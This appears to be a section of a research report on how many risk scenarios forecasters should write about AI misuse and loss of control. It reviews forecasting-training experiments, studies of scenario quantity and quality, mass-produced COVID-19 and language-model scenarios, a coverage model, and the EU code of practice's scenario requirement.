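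Only a randomised experiment can separate the effect of a method from the skill of the people using it. The closest such experiments come from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics and the economy, and the researchers scored these forecasts once the answers were known.

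Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned volunteers in the tournament's first year to training in probability, training in scenarios, or no training. The probability course taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more futures and use decision trees. Both trained groups forecast more accurately than the untrained group, and the probability course helped more.

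This looks like modest support for scenarios, but the scenario course also taught people not to predict too much change and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Someone who follows those two rules will usually get a better Brier score even without imagining any new futures, so the improvement could have come from the scenarios, the rules or both.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, followed the training over four years of forecasting tournaments. It took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. The module they tested, CHAMPS KNOW, covered reference classes, the search for information, updating, statistical models, reviews of past mistakes, the people and institutions involved, other perspectives and unexpected events. The last two overlap with scenario work.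 Everyone in the trained group got the whole module, so the result can't show what any one part contributed, and Chang and colleagues call for research that isolates the parts.

To isolate the effect of writing scenarios, researchers would have to give two groups the same lessons on probability and have only one group write scenarios before forecasting. The other group should spend the same amount of time thinking about the questions without writing scenarios, because extra thought alone could improve a forecast.

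Even a clear result might not carry over to AI disasters. Most tournament questions resolved within months, and many had usable reference classes, which gives probability training an advantage it wouldn't have here. Scenarios might help more when there is no base rate, or they might do more damage because forecasters would have nothing to check a convincing story against. Finding out would also take very many questions. If two forecasters give a disaster chances of 1% and 5% and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, so a fivefold disagreement changes the score by only 0.0024. Researchers who want an answer soon will have to use questions that resolve quickly, as the refugee experiment did.

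## Whether a few good scenarios serve better than many

Nobody has isolated how much forecasts improve from writing scenarios, so advice on how many to write rests mostly on the experience of practitioners, who tend to recommend small sets. Wicke and colleagues report that Amer, Daim and Jetter consider three to five scenarios sufficient, and that Pillkahn argues four give the most benefit for the work of drafting and evaluating them.

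A small set of scenarios takes less work to check, but a large set is more likely to include what ends up happening. Forecasters with many past cases can use them to see what a small set leaves out. They mostly can't do this for AI misuse and loss of control, so the size of the set matters more.

### Students who wrote three to six scenarios

The refugee experiment is the most direct evidence on how the number of scenarios relates to their quality. In December 2015, Wicke and colleagues asked 40 final-year students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to write scenarios for the next six months. Each student wrote between three and six. The researchers tested whether each student's median rating on a criterion rose or fell with the number of scenarios the student wrote. They found no significant relationship for relevance, plausibility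 or order effects. Ratings on the other two criteria, completeness and coherence, varied too little to test.

A study in which 40 students each wrote at least three scenarios concluded that quality didn't depend on quantity, but the test was weak. The students wrote 135 scenarios in total, only 15 above the minimum, so at most 15 students wrote more than three. Comparing this small group with the rest provides little evidence about sets of ten or thirty.

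The sample was also small. With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An experiment of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3, positive or negative, about half the time.

The students chose how many scenarios to write, which could hide a drop in quality from writing more. If keen students write more scenarios and also better ones, their keenness could cancel out any harm from dividing their time among five stories instead of three. Wicke and colleagues suggest that high motivation may partly explain why they saw so little loss of quality.

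Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022), in *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, studied the same question with people they had trained in the cone of plausibility. The participants wrote three scenarios on average, roughly a baseline, a best case and a worst case. The scenarios again rated high most often on coherence, and the type of scenario made no difference to quality. But the scenarios people wrote first were more likely than later ones to rate high on relevance and order effects.

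This drop in relevance among later scenarios could be a reason to stop early, since people may well get tired or run out of things to say. But relevance depends on how many contexts a scenario mentions, and someone who has described the economic and political background once may not bother to repeat it. A judge who rates each scenario separately would then mark the later ones down, even though someone reading the whole set would already have that background.

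The results of the two experiments are compatible. Suppose a student's scenarios rate high, medium and medium on relevance. The median is medium, and it stays medium if the student writes two more that also rate medium. A test that uses medians can therefore barely detect a drop after the first scenario, and the brainstorming students could have had the same drop.

Önkal and Dhami extended this work to the simple scenarios technique, again on migration. They looked at whether quality is related to the order in which people write their scenarios, the number of drivers, and the signs writers choose to monitor. The number of drivers is relevant to the choice between few and many scenarios because a writer with half an hour left can add a driver to an existing scenario instead of starting a new one.

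All three studies are about migration, which the Turkish students knew well from the news. People writing about AI agents on a power grid may run out of knowledge sooner, and the quality of their later scenarios may then drop more. A better experiment would randomly assign people to write either two or eight scenarios in the same amount of time, on several topics, and then score their forecasts.

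### The forecasts inside the scenarios

Wicke and colleagues could compare some of the students' claims with events, because Turkey made its decision a few weeks after the experiment. They took the 176 forecasts in the students' first scenarios and looked for evidence that each had come true between January and June 2016, mainly in sources they had chosen in advance, such as the BBC and the World Bank. They found it for 44%. The average across students was 45%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so some students did far better than others.

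It is hard to say whether 45% is good. The students gave no probabilities, so there is no Brier score, and a coin toss isn't a fair comparison because the forecasts weren't equally hard. About 78% of them were general. One student wrote that the ban "might affect unemployment rate", which would be hard to get wrong. But the researchers counted a forecast as inaccurate if they found no evidence for it, so some of the forecasts they marked inaccurate may have come true.

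Students who put more forecasts into their first scenario were neither more nor less accurate (r = 0.01). This result concerns the number of forecasts within one scenario, not the number of scenarios. The researchers left out the later scenarios because students might have anchored them on the first. That makes sense for a test of brainstorming, but it means we don't know whether a student's fourth scenario contained anything true that the first three had missed. The experiment measured how quantity relates to ratings of quality, but did not test whether writing more scenarios makes a forecaster more accurate.

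### Reasons to write many

Research on brainstorming gives some support to aiming for quantity. Paulus, Kohn and Arditti found in 2011 that people who tried to produce many ideas also produced better ones, according to Wicke and colleagues. An idea counted as good if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for both novelty and usefulness.

Wicke and colleagues say their students had no such instruction, and think one might have improved their scenarios too. But the task sheet asked for "as many as you can", so the students may already have had whatever benefit the instruction brings.

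The result for ideas may also not hold for scenarios. An idea can be a phrase, such as "the meters fail", and adding another takes almost no time. A scenario needs causes and consequences, so each additional one leaves less time for the others. Novelty also isn't one of the five criteria in the refugee experiment.

Writing more scenarios can also help by giving people more to choose from. If each scenario has a 10% chance of being excellent, a set of three has a 27% chance of containing at least one excellent scenario, and a set of thirty has a 96% chance. This only helps if somebody can tell which scenarios are excellent, and the scale from the refugee experiment wouldn't help much with that.

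The case against having only one scenario seems stronger than the case for having thirty. Wicke and colleagues cite work by Wright and Rowe on "frame blindness", in which people who concentrate on a single scenario can stop seeing the problem in any other way. A second or third scenario that differs in an important respect should largely prevent this.

### What another scenario does to a forecast

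Reading more scenarios can change a forecast even if they contain no new facts. Tversky and Koehler explained one way this happens in their support theory of 1994. They proposed that people judge how probable something is by weighing the support for it, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind, against the support for the alternative:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A. If somebody splits A into two possibilities and names them separately, their combined support tends to be greater than the support for A as a whole:

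s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance of a week-long blackout on an AI-run grid. The support is 1 for a blackout and 9 for no blackout, so the estimate is 10%. An analyst then presents three scenarios in which the cause is silent meters, a faulty software update or an attack. If each scenario has a support of 0.7, the total support for a blackout is 2.1, and the estimate almost doubles to 2.1 / (2.1 + 9) ≈ 19%, even if the forecaster already knew about all three dangers.

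The higher estimate may be the better one. In the fault-tree experiment, people gave too little weight to causes left off the list, and listing them would have corrected this. We can check both estimates against car repair records to see which is closer, but there is usually no such record for AI disasters, so a forecaster can't tell whether a longer list has corrected an error or introduced one. This is probably the best reason to be wary of large sets when historical analogues are scarce.

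A scenario with a different outcome can have the opposite effect. Wicke and colleagues describe an effect that Önkal, Goodwin and Gönül (2017) found and named scenario dilution. After people have made a forecast from one scenario, a second that points the other way can move them too far in its direction. For example, a forecaster who has read the grid story might put the chance of a long blackout at 20%. After reading a second scenario, in which engineers keep checking the agents' decisions, the forecaster might lower the estimate to 5% when only a drop to 15% was justified.

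The two effects don't reliably cancel out. Ten scenarios that all end in a blackout tend to raise the reader's estimate, and a single reassuring one at the end may lower it too much. The mix of outcomes and the reading order could matter as much as the number of scenarios.

A forecaster can at least make these effects visible by writing down a probability for the outcome before reading any scenarios, and again after each one. If the probability changes, the forecaster should be able to name the fact that changed it. It is reasonable to revise an estimate after learning that some meters send nothing during a power cut, but not just because there are now three stories about the outcome.

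### 213 scenarios about one pandemic

COVID-19 prompted organisations around the world to publish scenarios within a few months. *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios* (Crawford and Wright, 2022) collected 213 of them from 43 publications, most of which appeared in the first half of 2020. Two raters who didn't know what the researchers expected to find coded each scenario and discussed their differences until they agreed.

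| Feature | Share of the 213 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Authors worked apart from the people concerned and weren't experts on the subject | 77% |
| Written for a general audience | 66% |
| Described one short period, not a chain of events | 85% |
| Simple, such as a paragraph, bullet points or a trend with little narrative | 83% |
| Explored what could happen, not what the authors wanted | 63% |

Crawford and Wright count only the last of these features as a sign of high quality. Many of the simple scenarios would probably fail the test for causal detail that Stix and colleagues used for loss of control. Only five organisations revisited their scenarios, and one of them, PwC, updated its data but reprinted both scenarios word for word.

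Sixteen of the 43 publications (37%) included some implications for action. Crawford and Wright report 7.5%, but they divided the 16 publications by 213 scenarios.

Most of these organisations wrote only a few scenarios, so the large total isn't evidence that writing many scenarios makes them worse. The Economist Intelligence Unit published 48 in one publication, which leaves 165 for the other 42 publications, or about four each. The most common number was three, usually a best case, a worst case and something in between. The total was large because dozens of organisations each wrote a small set, and many of those sets had the same structure.

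Haste and distance from the people affected seem to be better explanations for the low quality. Decision-makers from the affected sectors took part in only five of the publications. Four of these had three or four scenarios, but the fifth had twelve. A consultancy wrote those twelve with healthcare experts and members of the US health system to help hospitals prepare. So a fairly large set can involve the people who will use it.

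Crawford and Wright say there is no optimal number of scenarios. They recommend more than two, to avoid a simple choice between good and bad futures, but warn that too many will be hard to tell apart. In their example, many of the 15 scenarios in a set about the autumn term at American universities overlapped. They couldn't find out whether any of the 213 scenarios had helped anyone, so they inferred the scenarios' value from the features in the table and others like them.

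### Thousands of scenarios from language models

Language models can produce the first draft of a scenario with almost no human effort. In *From Output to Process*, Morozumi and Hayashi (2025) asked 23 models for 25 risk scenarios each, three times, which produced 1,725 scenarios. All concerned CrossConnect, a small AI system that had matched 28 participants in a project for a Japanese television broadcaster. One expert judged every scenario and classed it as unusable if it contradicted the description of the system, was too abstract to act on, or described a general IT risk that had little to do with the system.

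The share of unusable scenarios averaged about 16% across the models, ranging from 0% for Llama 4 Maverick Turbo to 51% for o4-mini. The expert also compared the scenarios with problems that had occurred in the project, such as a bug that left some participants with few matches or none. Depending on the model, 9% to 58% of the scenarios corresponded to one of these problems. Models that used more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences didn't have a higher share of such scenarios, so fluent writing is a poor guide to which scenarios to keep.

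A high share of matches doesn't necessarily mean that a model found many different problems, since ten scenarios that describe the same bug in different words all count as matches. A forecaster who wants coverage would need to know how many separate problems the 25 scenarios included, which these percentages don't measure.

Whether a scenario counts as usable also depends on the judge. The expert rejected a scenario in which an intruder gets in through the developer's home Wi-Fi because it was a general IT risk. Yet Morozumi and Hayashi praise another scenario, in which malware infects the developer's home computer, for taking the system's circumstances into account. When the expert rated a sample of 173 scenarios again three months later, the ratings were nearly identical, but a second expert might have judged them differently.

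These rates come from models from 2025 or earlier and from a system with little potential for catastrophe, so they may not apply to scenarios of misuse or loss of control. Every request was for 25 scenarios, so the experiment can't show whether a model that writes only five would write better ones.

When scenarios take almost no effort to write, checking them becomes most of the work. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes a collection of 8,356 generated scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. A language model rated all of them, and workers rated 450. At three minutes each, a person would need about 418 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to read the whole collection.

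The model also rated the scenarios as more plausible than the workers did, with an average of 4.81 out of 5 compared with 4.03. It rated them as slightly less useful (3.38 compared with 3.70). Palta and colleagues found that written reasons influence language models' ratings of plausibility more than people's, so it seems risky to let a model filter out scenarios without human review.

Turning a scenario into a number takes much longer than three minutes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts estimate each parameter of a scenario from past frequencies, case studies and incident reports, and at least one expert in the field reviews the whole scenario. To test the review, the researchers sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities with reasons for each, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. If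 every scenario needed twelve probabilities, three scenarios would require 36 estimates and thirty would require 360. Loss-of-control scenarios also have no baseline without AI to start from.

### How much a set covers

An invented example shows how the number of scenarios trades off against their quality. Suppose a week-long blackout on an AI-run grid could happen by five routes, which would account for 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of such blackouts. Writers don't know these shares, but they think of each route roughly in proportion to its share, and each scenario is independent of the others. A set of scenarios covers a route if at least one usable scenario describes it.

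With n usable scenarios, the chance of missing a route with share p is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average share of blackouts that the set covers is therefore:

coverage = Σ p × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

If each scenario has only a probability q of being usable, then (1 − p)ⁿ becomes (1 − qp)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the results if none of the writers ever thinks of the 20% route and they divide their attention among the other four in the same proportions as before.

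| Set | Average coverage | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 usable scenarios | 63% | 58% |
| 10 usable scenarios | 88% | 73% |
| 30 scenarios, each with a 10% chance of being usable | 57% | 53% |

Ten usable scenarios are clearly better than three. Thirty scenarios that each have a one-in-ten chance of being usable are slightly worse than three good ones. On average three of the thirty are usable, but the number varies, and about 4% of the time there are none. Somebody also has to find and discard the unusable ones, which average 27.

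The last row depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is an assumption. If 12% were usable, the thirty scenarios would do as well as the three good ones. If 84% were usable, as in the experiment with 23 language models, the thirty would cover 98%. But the standard for "usable" in that experiment was low, and a scenario could meet it without much causal detail. For scenarios detailed enough to support a forecast, the right figure could be far lower, and nobody has measured it.

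Extra scenarios help most with rare routes. The 5% route appears in a set of three 14% of the time and in a set of ten 40% of the time. A set needs 14 usable scenarios to have a better than even chance of including it. If that route would also do the most damage, average coverage understates the benefit of a larger set, because it counts every blackout as equally bad.

With the blind spot, no number of scenarios can cover more than 80%, and going from three to ten adds about 14 percentage points instead of 26. Such blind spots are a serious problem for AI scenarios, because their authors often read one another's work, and for sets of scenarios written by a single language model. A fourth scenario from a metering engineer might add more than ten more from the person who wrote the first three.

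Choosing scenarios deliberately can make up for having few of them. Three scenarios about the three most likely routes would cover 85%, almost as much as ten independent ones. But this requires knowing which routes are most likely. Three different routes picked at random would cover only 60% on average, so variety alone isn't enough.

### Many sketches and a few full scenarios

It makes sense to sketch many scenarios but develop only a few. Several people who know different things could each write short sketches without seeing the others' work. Each sketch needs an outcome and its main causes, but no probabilities. Somebody then groups the sketches by the route to the outcome, much as Carlucci and colleagues reduced 250 loss scenarios to a few dozen types. The team then develops a handful in full.

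When historical analogues are scarce, developed scenarios are more useful to forecasters than sketches, because some of their individual steps have historical precedents. A sketch is usually too vague to identify those steps. Sketches are still useful as a reminder that the developed scenarios are only some of the routes to an outcome, and that the outcome is more likely than any one of them.

The sketches can also help a team decide when to stop writing more. Under the Good–Turing estimate from statistics, the chance that the next sketch will describe a new route is roughly the number of routes seen exactly once, divided by the number of sketches so far. If a team has twenty sketches and four routes appear only once, the chance is about 20%, so it is worth continuing. If only one route appears once, the chance is about 5%. The estimate assumes that the next sketch comes from the same sort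 of people as the earlier ones, so it can't detect a blind spot that they all share. When the estimate is low, it is a good time to ask somebody from another field for a sketch.

### The European Union's code of practice

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write risk scenarios, but the code doesn't set a number. It requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios, at an "appropriate" level of detail, for each systemic risk that a developer identifies. The developer then uses the scenarios as a basis for modelling each risk. The risks that every signatory has to consider include loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons.

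Leaving the number of scenarios open seems sensible, because there is little evidence for any particular number, and a developer could easily meet a minimum of thirty with thirty versions of the same story. But it also lets a developer call almost any set of scenarios appropriate. It would help if developers published the routes to harm they considered, which ones they developed in full, and why they left out the rest, with dangerous details removed. A developer with only three scenarios for loss of control could then defend that number, and a critic could challenge it by naming a route missing from the list.
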